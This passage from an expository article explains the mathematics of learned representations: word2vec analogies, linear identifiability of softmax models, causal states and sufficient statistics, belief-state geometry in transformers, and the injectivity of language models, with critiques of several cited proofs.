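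Fournier and Dunbar also warn that scores on the standard test depend on more than parallel directions. An answer can be correct because "queen" was already close to "king". By more direct measures, the difference vectors between related words are closer to perpendicular than to parallel, although they align more than those of unrelated pairs. Another explanation, *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), drew the objection that opposite sides of equal length don't make a parallelogram in more than two dimensions. Its revised version states additional assumptions.

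Korchinski and colleagues derive the matching ratios from a simple model of meaning, in which each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or male, coded as +1 and −1. Each attribute affects which words occur together independently of the others, so probabilities multiply across attributes and PMI adds. The two-word language has a single attribute, and every entry of its matrix equals −0.223 + 0.693ab, where a and b are the attribute values of the two words. With two attributes, king is (+1, +1), man (−1, +1), woman (−1, −1) and queen (+1, −1), so king − man + woman equals queen exactly. This remains true when each axis is stretched by the strength of its attribute.

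This account also explains why analogies still worked in an experiment that removed all co-occurrences between the paired words, such as "king" with "queen". Those entries are a tiny part of the matrix, and the rest still determines the attributes. The account doesn't fit words with several meanings, such as "bank", or attributes that form a hierarchy.

### Which approximation does training find?

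The PMI formula describes an optimum that short vectors can't reach, and it turns out to be a poor guide to where they end up. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, therefore approximated the loss and solved the approximation exactly. They gave words and contexts the same vectors and replaced each logarithm in the loss with a quadratic in the dot product. Completing the square turns the loss into a weighted squared distance between the dot products and a new target,

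M*(i,j) = 2[P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)] / [P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)],

when real and random pairs have equal weights. In the two-word language its entries are 0.462 and −0.857, close to the PMI values. For a pair that never occurs, M* is −2, where PMI is minus infinity.

If the weights also make every entry count equally, the best d-dimensional table consists of the top d eigenvectors of M*, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. This holds when those eigenvalues aren't negative, a condition easily met in practice. The solution is unique up to an orthogonal transformation, unless the dth and (d+1)th largest eigenvalues are equal.

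The training path has a formula as well. Let y be the squared strength of the embedding along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. In suitable units of time,

dy/dt = y(λ − y).

Each direction grows exponentially at first and levels off at its eigenvalue λ after a time of about (1/λ) log(λ/y₀), where y₀ is its starting value. From a start of 0.0001, a direction with eigenvalue 1 emerges around time 9 and one with eigenvalue 0.5 around time 17. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as using fewer dimensions. Karkada and colleagues proved this for starting vectors that already line up with the eigenvectors. For small random starting vectors, their derivation has a step that still needs a rigorous bound.

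They tested the theory with 200-dimensional vectors, a vocabulary of 10,000 words and two billion tokens of Wikipedia.

| Method | Analogies solved |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Training on the approximate loss | 65.1% |
| Direct factorisation of M* | 66.3% |
| Direct factorisation of positive PMI | 50.6% |
| Direct factorisation of PMI | 8.4% |

Plain PMI does badly because an unweighted fit uses most of its capacity on rare pairs, which have very large negative entries. The strongest directions in the trained vectors corresponded to broad Wikipedia topics (biography, government and geography), but the hundredth had no clear meaning. The difference between two related words was mostly a combination of a few strong directions, and weaker ones added increasing amounts of noise.

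Whether directions emerge one at a time depends on the weighting as well as the text. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a related model with a squared loss in which a suitable reweighting makes all directions emerge together. For most weightings of the word2vec loss, Karkada and colleagues can't say which low-rank table training reaches, and their results don't cover the separate word and context vectors that standard word2vec uses.

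## When do two language models with the same predictions share a representation?

Word2vec's loss has a known optimum, which gives the ideal dot products in terms of the statistics of the text. We have no such formula for large language models, but we can still compare two of them. Suppose both use M-dimensional vectors and assign the same probability to every output after every input. The first has embeddings f(x) and unembeddings g(y), and the second has f′(x) and g′(y). In the three-word example, an invertible matrix A turned f into f′. Roeder and colleagues proved that, under the diversity condition, such a matrix always exists.

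### The likelihood-ratio proof

Choose two outputs, y and y₀, and divide the probability of one by that of the other. Both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, so it cancels, and

log[p(y|x)/p(y₀|x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

The second model has the same probabilities, so its vectors must give the same number:

f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

Now keep y₀ as a fixed reference, or pivot, and write this equation for M other outputs y₁, …, y_M. Put the first model's M difference vectors g(yᵢ) − g(y₀) into the columns of a square matrix L, and the second model's into L′. The M equations become

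L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x).

If both matrices are invertible, then

f′(x) = Af(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ.

A is the same for every input, because L and L′ contain only unembeddings. This completes the proof for the embeddings.

We can apply the proof to the three-word example. With "fish" as the pivot, the first model's differences are (0, −1) for "cat" and (−1, 0) for "dog". The second model's are (0, −1) and (−0.5, 0.5). If some text has the embedding (a, b) in the first model and (u, v) in the second, the two equations are −v = −b and −0.5u + 0.5v = −a. Their only solution is u = 2a + b and v = b, so the matrix that takes (a, b) to (u, v) is the one we used to build the second model.

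The relation between the unembeddings follows from the same equation. Substituting f′(x) = Af(x) gives

f(x)·Aᵀ(g′(y) − g′(y₀)) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

If the embeddings span the whole space, two vectors that have the same dot product with every embedding must be equal. Therefore

g′(y) − g′(y₀) = A⁻ᵀ(g(y) − g(y₀)).

Subtracting the pivot is essential because adding one vector to every unembedding leaves the predictions unchanged. Roeder and colleagues omit this step in an appendix and conclude that a matrix alone relates the two sets of unembeddings. The three-word model is a counterexample. Its vectors for "cat" and "dog" add up to its vector for "fish", and any matrix would preserve that equation. Adding (5, 5) to all three vectors breaks the equation without changing any probability. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) gives the correct relation.

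Many output layers also add a constant, called a bias, to each score. The proof covers these layers if we append a 1 to every embedding and each bias to the matching unembedding. The two models' original embeddings then agree up to an invertible matrix and a constant shift.

Roeder and colleagues adapted the argument from work on nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover hidden factors. Their version assumes nothing about how the data arose, which makes it simpler but means it establishes only statistical identifiability.

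### The diversity condition

The diversity condition has two parts. The proof requires M + 1 outputs whose unembeddings differ in M independent directions, and the result for unembeddings also requires embeddings that span the space. In the version of Marconato and colleagues, only one of the two models has to satisfy the condition. One is enough because models with the same predictions have the same table of log-ratios log[p(y|x)/p(y₀|x)], with one row per input and one column per output. If one model satisfies the condition, the table has rank M, and a second M-dimensional model can produce the same table only if its embeddings and unembedding differences also span the space.

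The theorem's conclusion fails for a classifier with two classes and two dimensions. Let the unembeddings be (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 0) for "dog". The only difference vector is (1, 0), so an image with embedding (a, b) has log-odds of a in favour of "cat", and b has no effect. Suppose two images have embeddings (1, 1) and (2, 2). Another classifier with the same unembeddings could give them the embeddings (1, 5) and (2, −3) and make the same predictions. No matrix maps the original embeddings to the new ones, because the second image's embedding is twice the first's in the original classifier but not in the other.

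A classifier with K classes has at most K − 1 independent differences, so the theorem requires K ≥ M + 1. Some image classifiers don't meet this requirement. ResNet-50, for example, has 2,048 dimensions before its output layer, but ImageNet, the dataset it is usually trained on, has 1,000 classes. At least 1,049 independent directions in its representation therefore have no effect on its predictions. Language models typically have more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 dimensions.

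Having enough outputs doesn't guarantee diversity. Marconato and colleagues give an example with three tokens in two dimensions, whose unembeddings are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The differences between these unembeddings all point along the second axis, so a model can add a cosine wave to the first coordinate of its embeddings without changing its predictions.

Roeder and colleagues consider the condition mild for neural networks because randomly drawn vectors are linearly dependent with probability zero. But this rules out only exact dependence. If a trained model's difference vectors are almost dependent, L′ is nearly singular, and a tiny change in the probabilities can correspond to a large change in the embeddings. This matters in practice because real models are only nearly equal in distribution.

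### Models that fit, and the tests of 2020

In models of the softmax form, the candidate outputs can differ between inputs, and g can be a second neural network instead of a lookup table.

| Model | Input x | Output y | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | An image | A class | All classes |
| GPT-type language model | The text so far | The next token | The vocabulary |
| BERT | Text with some tokens hidden | A hidden token | The vocabulary |
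| Contrastive predictive coding | Part of an image | Another part of the same image | The right part and parts of other images |

Contrastive predictive coding learns from unlabelled images by finding the patch that belongs with a given one. Each patch is a possible output, so the model has far more outputs than a classifier, which makes diversity easier to achieve. Word2vec applies a separate sigmoid to each score, so it doesn't have the softmax form.

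In 2020, Roeder and colleagues tested the theorem in three settings. The first was a simulation built to satisfy every assumption. They divided points in the plane radially into 18 classes and trained a network with a two-dimensional representation to predict the classes. They used its predictions as the true labels, so a network of the same design could in principle match them perfectly. Two new networks, trained from different random starts, reached nearly the same representation up to a linear map after about 4,000 steps, as measured by canonical correlation analysis (CCA).

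The second test used contrastive predictive coding on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Given a patch from the top half of a photograph, the model had to identify the matching patch from the bottom half. The representations of separately trained models became more similar as training went on, and were more similar when the models had more training data or wider hidden layers (from 64 to 8,192 units). This would be expected if better-trained and larger models come closer to a shared optimum, although the theorem covers only models that have reached it.

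The third test compared the four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers were much more similar across models than three earlier layers were. This fits the theory, which covers only the last layer, but the models don't meet the theorem's assumptions, because they have different widths and don't make identical predictions. To limit spurious correlations, Roeder and colleagues reduced each layer to its 16, 64, 256 or 768 principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most, before scoring similarity. An invertible matrix can change which directions those are, so the score can be low even when an exact linear map exists.

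### Models of different widths

The 2020 theorem requires equal widths and the diversity condition. Marconato and colleagues removed both requirements by ignoring the parts of each vector that never affect a prediction.

For example, suppose a three-dimensional model's embeddings all have the form (a, b, 0), and its unembedding differences all have the form (c, 0, d). Every dot product is ac, so b and d have no effect. A one-dimensional model with embedding a and unembedding difference c makes the same predictions.

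In general, let F be the space that the embeddings span and G the space that the unembedding differences span. Let S be the projection of G onto F, and T the projection of F onto G. Only the part of an embedding that lies in S and the part of an unembedding difference that lies in T affect their dot product. S and T have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity. This dimension is 1 in the example above and always equals the rank of the table of log-ratios.

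They then define extended linear equivalence. Write P_S for the projection onto S, g₀(y) for g(y) − g(y₀), and primes for the second model. Two models are equivalent in this sense if their effective complexities are equal and

P_S′f′(x) = A·P_S f(x) and P_T′g₀′(y) = B·P_T g₀(y),

where A and B are invertible between these subspaces and AᵀB = P_S P_T. Their theorem is that two models have the same output distribution if and only if they are equivalent in this way. The proof starts from the same log-ratios, but replaces the inverse of L′ with a pseudo-inverse, which undoes a matrix only in the directions that the matrix doesn't send to zero. If the widths are equal and the diversity condition holds, S and T are the whole space, AᵀB is the identity matrix, and the 2020 result returns.

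A model with 768-dimensional embeddings can have the same output distribution as one with 1,600-dimensional embeddings. If it does, a linear map connects the parts of their embeddings that affect the output. The other parts can differ in any way. This result requires the models to share a vocabulary, although Marconato and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for the tokens that two vocabularies have in common.

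### Linear properties that hold in all equivalent models or none

So far, "linear" has described the relation between two models. Interpretability researchers more often report linear patterns within one model, for instance that the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". If one model has such a pattern, must every model with the same predictions have it?

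For parallel unembedding differences, the log-ratio formula gives the answer. Marconato and colleagues show that the two vectors are parallel within T exactly when there is a non-zero constant β such that, for every text s,

log[p(easy|s)/p(easiest|s)] = β·log[p(lucky|s)/p(luckiest|s)].

This condition depends only on probabilities, so if it holds for one model, it holds for every model with the same output distribution. The parts of the vectors outside T don't affect predictions and needn't be parallel.

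Their main theorem concerns a property called relational linearity. Take a text s, such as "All roads lead to Rome", and add a question q, such as "What is the written language?" The model now has one embedding for the text, f(s), and another for the text followed by the question, f(sq). The model represents the question linearly if there are a matrix K and a vector k such that, for every text,

f(sq) = Kf(s) + k.

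The equation only needs to hold within a chosen subspace Γ of the unembedding space, such as the one that distinguishes the names of languages. When it does, a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, could predict how the model would answer from the text's embedding f(s) alone.

With equal widths and diversity, relational linearity carries over to any equivalent model in one line. If Γ is the whole space, then

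f′(sq) = Af(sq) = AKA⁻¹f′(s) + Ak,

so the second model represents the question linearly too, with the matrix AKA⁻¹. Without diversity, two conditions are necessary. Γ must lie within T, and the directions of f(s) that K uses to compute the answer must lie within S. If K used a direction outside S, an equivalent model could bend that direction arbitrarily and destroy the linear relation.

The theorem doesn't imply that any particular model will have these properties, since "none" is one of the two possibilities. Marconato and colleagues give two reasons why training may not bring models to a shared distribution, even in principle. A fixed-width model has limited effective complexity, which may be too low for real text, and softmax gives every token sequence a positive probability, although some sequences never occur.

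They also point out that the theorem doesn't explain why researchers often find parallel vectors when they plot a model's principal components. The theorem allows large distortions outside S and T, which would dominate those plots. The models may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or the architecture or training algorithm may keep the distortions small.

### Embeddings as log-probabilities of concepts

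The theorems above compare models with one another. To connect embeddings with meaning, we need assumptions about where the text comes from. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that a set of discrete concepts, such as topic, sentiment and tense, generates both the context x and the next token y. Given the concepts, x and y are independent. Let c stand for one setting of all the concepts. Their conclusion is that, approximately,

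f(x) = Hℓ(x) + b,

where ℓ(x) is the list of log p(c|x) for all possible settings, H is a matrix and b is a constant vector. In other words, the embedding is a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concepts given the context.

The derivation begins with Bayes' rule, which gives, for any possible c,

log p(y|x) = log p(c|x) + log p(y|c) − log p(c|x,y).

Liu and colleagues average this equation over c with weights p(c|y), subtract the equation for a pivot token, stack the results for M tokens and invert L as before. This gives

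f(x) = Hℓ(x) + b − r(x).

The entries of H come from the differences p(c|yᵢ) − p(c|y₀). The remainder r(x) comes from the averages of log p(c|x,y) and depends on the context, so the result is useful only if r(x) is negligible.

They first consider the case in which the context and the next token together determine every concept. One setting c* then has p(c*|x,y) = 1, so its logarithm is zero, and they conclude that the remainder vanishes. But the weights in the average, p(c|y), depend only on the token. If the token is compatible with any other setting, the average includes log 0, which is minus infinity. For example, "bank" may be compatible with both finance and rivers. A context that shows which meaning is intended gives the other probability zero, but the average still includes both.

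The step is valid if the token alone determines all the concepts. Then p(y|x) = p(y|c)p(c|x), where c is the setting that belongs to y, so the log-probability of the concepts differs from that of the token only by a constant for each token. But solving the likelihood-ratio proof for f(x) already gives the embedding as a linear function of the log-ratios of token probabilities. Calling the tokens' groups "concepts" therefore adds an interpretation but no new constraint on the embedding.

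Liu and colleagues also treat the more realistic case in which context and token almost determine the concepts, so that all settings but one have a small total probability ε. They add two conditions on the tokens that appear in L:

- The distributions p(c|yᵢ) and p(c|y₀) must become so similar that their difference shrinks faster than 1/|log ε|.
- For every c, log p(c|x,yᵢ) and log p(c|x,y₀) must differ by at most a small number δ, which approaches zero.

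Each condition controls part of the remainder, but both also restrict the embedding itself. The entries of H come from the differences that the first condition makes small. The second condition is more restrictive still. By Bayes' rule, the difference between its two logarithms is

log[p(yᵢ|c)/p(y₀|c)] − log[p(yᵢ|x)/p(y₀|x)].

The first term doesn't involve the context, so if the whole expression is within δ of zero for every context, the log-odds of the two tokens can't vary by more than 2δ between contexts. With δ = 0.1, their odds could change by at most a factor of 1.22. In real text, the odds of "Rome" against "Paris" change far more than that between a sentence about Italy and one about France. Since these tokens' differences span the space, the whole embedding would have to be nearly constant if L stays fixed. Liu and colleagues intend the condition to apply only to concept settings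 relevant to the context, which is milder, but the same limit then applies to any two contexts that share a relevant setting.

The experiments support a linear encoding of concepts and don't depend on this derivation. In simulations with three binary concepts, linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately when the model was given more of the variables that the concepts generated. Liu and colleagues also tested Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek models on 27 binary concepts, using pairs of words that differ in only one concept. For each concept, they computed the difference between the paired words' representations and trained a linear classifier to distinguish them. Each classifier aligned much more closely with its own concept's difference vector than with the others. Any account in which concepts have their own directions would predict this result, so it doesn't specifically support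 the log-probability account.

### When gradient descent supplies the missing constraint

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) assumes that concepts are binary and that each token determines all of them. A context fixes only some of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next token may be "king" or "queen". The probability of each token depends only on the concepts that the context fixes.

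Jiang and colleagues ask when all pairs of tokens that differ only in a given concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" for gender, have parallel unembedding differences. Their first answer is that, in every context that leaves gender open, the model's log-odds between the two tokens in each pair must equal the overall log-odds of the two genders. The unembedding differences then all have the same dot product with each such context's embedding, so their projections onto the span of those embeddings are equal.

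The condition holds if the concepts are independent, but in real text they rarely are, since the odds of a male word vary with the profession or century under discussion. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is restrictive. The condition also excludes contexts that fix gender, such as "The queen's husband is a", after which the model should give "woman" a probability of zero, making the log-odds infinite.

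Their second answer relies on these zero probabilities. As with word pairs that never occur in word2vec's training text, no finite vectors are optimal, so training keeps pushing them further in some direction. To find that direction, Jiang and colleagues study a simplified problem with two contexts, one that fixes only the concept's value at 1 and one that fixes it at 0. Call their embeddings f₁ and f₀, and let Δ be the unembedding difference for one pair of tokens. The loss for that pair is

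exp(−Δ·f₁) + exp(Δ·f₀).

This is the loss of a classifier trained to separate f₁ from f₀. Earlier work on optimisation showed that gradient descent on such a loss turns Δ towards the direction that separates the two examples by the widest margin. Suppose f₁ = (1, 1) and f₀ = (−1, 1). Wherever Δ starts, its second coordinate shrinks towards zero while its first keeps growing, so its direction approaches (1, 0). Because f₁ and f₀ are the same for every pair of tokens, all the difference vectors end up parallel. If the embeddings are trained at the same time, and all the vectors start perpendicular and equally long, the differences also become parallel to f₁ − f₀.

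The data alone cannot determine this last result. An invertible matrix A keeps parallel directions among unembeddings parallel, but it can change the angle between an embedding and an unembedding, because one is multiplied by A and the other by A⁻ᵀ. With the matrix from the three-word example, an embedding difference and an unembedding difference that both equal (1, 0) become (2, 0) and (0.5, −0.5), which are 45 degrees apart, while the predictions stay the same. If trained models reliably show such alignment, the cause must be the training procedure or the architecture.

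Jiang and colleagues simulated their model with three to seven concepts, random dependencies between them, and as many dimensions as concepts. The average cosine similarity between difference vectors for the same concept was above 0.97 among unembeddings, among embeddings, and between the two. The concepts were generally not independent, so the log-odds condition can't explain this result. Training with Adam instead of stochastic gradient descent produced a similar pattern.

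In the language model LLaMA-2, Jiang and colleagues averaged the embedding differences between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences, and compared the result with unembedding directions for 27 concepts. The French–Spanish direction was among the closest matches, as the theory predicts, but the cosine similarities were far lower than in the simulations. One possible reason is that the simplified problem leaves out many terms in a language model's training loss. Natural language also breaks the assumption that each token determines every concept, since a word like "bank" doesn't determine its own topic.

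## What must any optimal predictor keep about the past?

Linear identifiability concerns only the embedding just before the softmax output layer in one family of models. An older body of theory applies to predictors of any design. It describes which differences between pasts a predictor can ignore and still make the best possible predictions.

### Sufficient statistics

A statistic is any function of the data. In the 1920s, Ronald Fisher called a statistic sufficient for an unknown parameter if, once we know its value, the rest of the data provide no further information about the parameter. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times to estimate its chance of landing heads. The number of heads is sufficient because, whatever the coin's bias, all sequences with the same number of heads are equally likely. The full list of tosses is also sufficient, but it includes their order, which is irrelevant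 to the estimate.

A sufficient statistic is minimal if we can compute it from every other sufficient statistic, an idea that Erich Lehmann and Henry Scheffé developed in 1950. The number of heads is minimal, and we can compute it from the full list of coin flips. The list is not minimal, because we can't compute it from the number of heads.

In prediction, the future takes the place of the unknown parameter. A function T of the past is sufficient if

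P(future | T(past)) = P(future | past).

### Causal states

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, constructed the minimal sufficient statistic for predicting a sequence of symbols. They treat two pasts s and s′ as equivalent when

P(future | s) = P(future | s′) for every possible future, of any length.

Each group of equivalent pasts is a causal state. "Causal" has a weak meaning here, namely that one state regularly leads to another.

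Every predictor that uses a function of the past groups together pasts with the same function value. Let R be the group that such a predictor assigns to the past, S the causal state, and F the next L symbols. The entropy of F given R, H[F|R], is the average uncertainty about F, in bits, that remains once we know R. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that causal states are optimal, minimal and unique.

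R is a function of the past, so it can't contain more information about the future than the past does. By definition, the causal state S gives the same distribution over futures as the past. Therefore H[F|R] ≥ H[F|S] for every L, so S is optimal.

To prove minimality, suppose the rival predicts equally well. If one of its groups mixed pasts from two causal states, its prediction for that group would be an average of two different distributions, and averaging increases uncertainty. For example, if one past always leads to 0 and an equally common one always leads to 1, merging them raises the uncertainty about the next symbol from zero to one bit. Each of the rival's groups must therefore lie inside a single causal state. This makes S a function of R, and a function of R can't have more entropy than R, so H[S] ≤ H[R].

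For uniqueness, suppose that H[R] = H[S] as well. Both sides of the identity

H[S] − H[S|R] = H[R] − H[R|S]

measure the information that R and S share. Since R determines S, H[S|R] is zero, so H[R|S] must be zero too. Each grouping then determines the other, and they differ only in their labels.

These results allow exceptions among pasts that have probability zero. They also assume that the process is stationary, meaning its statistics don't change over time, and that we know its probabilities exactly. Minimality depends on predicting futures of every length, because a predictor that only had to give the next symbol's probabilities could use fewer groups. Minimality doesn't depend much on how we score the predictions. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* notes that sufficient states support the best strategy under any reasonable loss function.

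The theorems determine which pasts a minimal predictor groups together, but not where a network puts those groups in its representation space. A network with three causal states could place them at the corners of a triangle or along a line in any order. The representation is therefore unique only up to an arbitrary invertible map.

### Two random bits and their XOR

A standard example is a process that repeatedly emits two new random bits and then their exclusive or (XOR), which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* (2017) points out that any two bits of the sequence are statistically independent, so a search for pairwise correlations would find only noise. An observer who knows where each triple begins needs five causal states.

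| State | Situation | Share of the time | Chance that the next bit is 0 | Possible next two bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A new triple is about to start | 1/3 | 1/2 | 00, 01, 10, 11 |
| B₀ | The first bit was 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 00, 11 |
| B₁ | The first bit was 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 01, 10 |
| C₀ | The two bits were equal | 1/6 | 1 | 00, 01 |
| C₁ | The two bits differed | 1/6 | 0 | 10, 11 |

The entropy of the state is (1/3) log₂ 3 + 4 × (1/6) log₂ 6, or about 2.25 bits. This is more than the 2 bits of information that the past and future of the sequence share, according to *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*. An optimal predictor can therefore need more bits of memory than the past and future share.

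States A, B₀ and B₁ all give even odds for the next bit, so an output layer that only has to produce those odds can merge the three. This lowers the entropy by exactly one bit, to 1.25 bits. But the network must preserve the distinction elsewhere, because the prediction one step later depends on it. If the first bit is no longer available anywhere in the network, the third bit looks random, and the average loss rises from 2/3 of a bit per symbol to a full bit.

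### Belief states

An observer who starts in the middle of the sequence doesn't know where the triples begin and has to infer it. The usual tool is a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Write the belief as a row vector η, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entries are the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one given state to another. After seeing x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

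η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of x. For the XOR process, the sequence 0010 produces these beliefs:

| Bits seen | A | B₀ | B₁ | C₀ | C₁ | Chance that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 00 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
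| 0010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first observation changes the observer's belief about the state but not the odds of the next bit. After four bits of this sequence, the observer knows the state exactly. Other sequences take longer. *Spectral Simplicity* counts 31 temporary states of uncertainty and five permanent states, for a total of 36 causal states.

Unlike causal states, belief states have a geometry. Each belief is a list of probabilities, so it is a point in a simplex (a triangle for three hidden states, a tetrahedron for four). This geometry depends on the chosen model, and infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process. The usual choice is a model with as few states as possible.

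### Reading beliefs from a transformer

The theorems don't require a network to copy the geometry of the simplex. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether trained transformers do so anyway. They trained small transformers on sequences from known hidden Markov models, computed the correct belief after each input, and used linear regression to predict it from the network's activations. The regression can detect the geometry only up to stretching, rotation and shifts.

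Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols, and the possible beliefs about its hidden state form a fractal inside a triangle. The regression found a closely matching fractal in a two-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional final layer. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the predicted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. However, in Mess3 the belief is a linear function of the next-symbol probabilities, so the regression would find the same fractal in a network that represented only those probabilities.

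The XOR process is a better test because different beliefs can give the same next-bit probabilities. The regression failed to recover the 36 belief states from the final layer, as it would if that layer had merged some of them. It also failed on every other single layer, but succeeded when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all layers into one vector. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (R² is the share of variation that a fit explains). The R² was only 0.31 for distances between next-bit probabilities. The joined vector gives the regression many more coordinates, so this is weaker evidence than success in a single layer. The linear geometry also isn't necessary for good predictions. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the XOR task perfectly without representing beliefs linearly.

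*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same geometry in recurrent networks and describes how attention builds it in transformers. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues tested which of two geometries transformers learn when both group pasts identically. Suppose a process has two independent hidden coins, and the observer believes they show heads with probabilities p and q. A joint representation lists the four products pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q and (1 − p)(1 − q), which vary in three dimensions. A factored representation lists only p and q. We can compute each representation from the other, so the sufficiency theorems favour neither.

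The experiment used five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, so the joint version varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored one in 10. The transformers saw only a single combined symbol at each step. After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in their activations, whereas the joint version would have needed 135. Wider models that had room for the whole joint version gave similar results. When the processes weren't quite independent, the networks still learned the factored version first, even though it made their predictions worse, and added dimensions later. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports factored beliefs about processes that influence each other, and shows that editing activations can change each belief separately.

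The first experiments, in 2024, used tiny networks and artificial data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues instead gave six openly available language models prompts of 20,000 symbols from hidden Markov models. They used 40 such processes, 30 of them newly designed and so unlikely to be in the training data. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a best-layer R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The probes did better than next-symbol probabilities could explain, except in Mess3, where theory predicts no difference. Overwriting the belief subspace by patching or steering left predictions about as accurate as before, while inserting an unrelated belief made them much worse. This suggests that the models use the beliefs, which the 2024 experiments hadn't tested. But Balcells and colleagues selected processes that the models predicted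 well, and a probe trained on one process also decoded the beliefs of related processes better than it should have, so some of the information was generic.

In ordinary text, nobody knows the true hidden states, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known one. While a language model wrote ordinary text, he pushed its activations in one of eight directions, and the active direction moved at random between neighbours on a ring. A small transformer trained on this text represented the correct belief with an R² of 0.49. A control network trained on text that used the same directions without the ring reached 0.41. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the current direction, and only about 0.08 came from representing which direction was likely to come next.

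### Why networks need not forget

A recurrent network carries all its information about the past in a single state, so that state must be sufficient for the network to predict optimally. A transformer can access earlier tokens directly at each step. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that next-token prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that the vector fed to the output layer is a sufficient statistic. For some sequences, that vector can lack information about the more distant future. A transformer that exactly merged A, B₀ and B₁ in its last layer would be an example.

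In practice, exact merging almost never happens. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026) proved that transformer language models map different prompts to different final states with probability one. The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of no volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because some choice of weights makes an attention head copy the first token on which the prompts differ. Randomly drawn starting weights therefore separate the two prompts with probability one, and the same holds for all pairs at once because a limited context allows only finitely many prompts.

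Training preserves this property because a gradient step is also an analytic map and cannot squeeze a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume. The theorem covers any finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, including steps on small batches. It requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts, which form about 5 billion pairs, and found none in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest final states, appended every possible token to each, and found no collisions among the more than 343 billion resulting pairs per model. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits didn't produce any either.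 Their algorithm SipIt recovered 100 prompts exactly from GPT-2's hidden states by trying candidate tokens at each position until the state matched, though it requires the states at all positions, not just the last.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, and a counting argument shows that it can't hold for every model on an actual computer. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models that Balcells and colleagues tested, accepts up to 262,144 tokens, and its final state has 4,096 coordinates. In 32-bit arithmetic, that state has at most 2^131,072 possible values, but two different tokens are enough to form 2^262,144 full-length prompts. Some of these prompts must share a final state, even if nobody ever finds two that do.

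Injectivity is compatible with the theorems about causal states because optimal prediction sets only a lower limit on what a predictor keeps. A network that represents every prompt differently groups prompts as finely as possible, and each group falls within a single causal state, as the minimality proof requires. The cross-entropy loss doesn't penalise the extra detail as long as the predictions are right. We can also infer little about learning from injectivity, since it already holds for random weights, whereas the belief geometry appears only with training. In the XOR experiment, the final layer almost certainly retained traces of all the distinctions, but not in a form that linear regression could recover.

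Under the diversity condition, different final embeddings always give different next-token probabilities. An injective model that meets this condition therefore can't make exactly the same prediction after "2 + 3 =" and "3 + 2 =", even if the correct predictions are identical, so it can only come close to the optimum. This is consistent with the injectivity theorem because the theorem covers finite training runs, which needn't reach the exact optimum.

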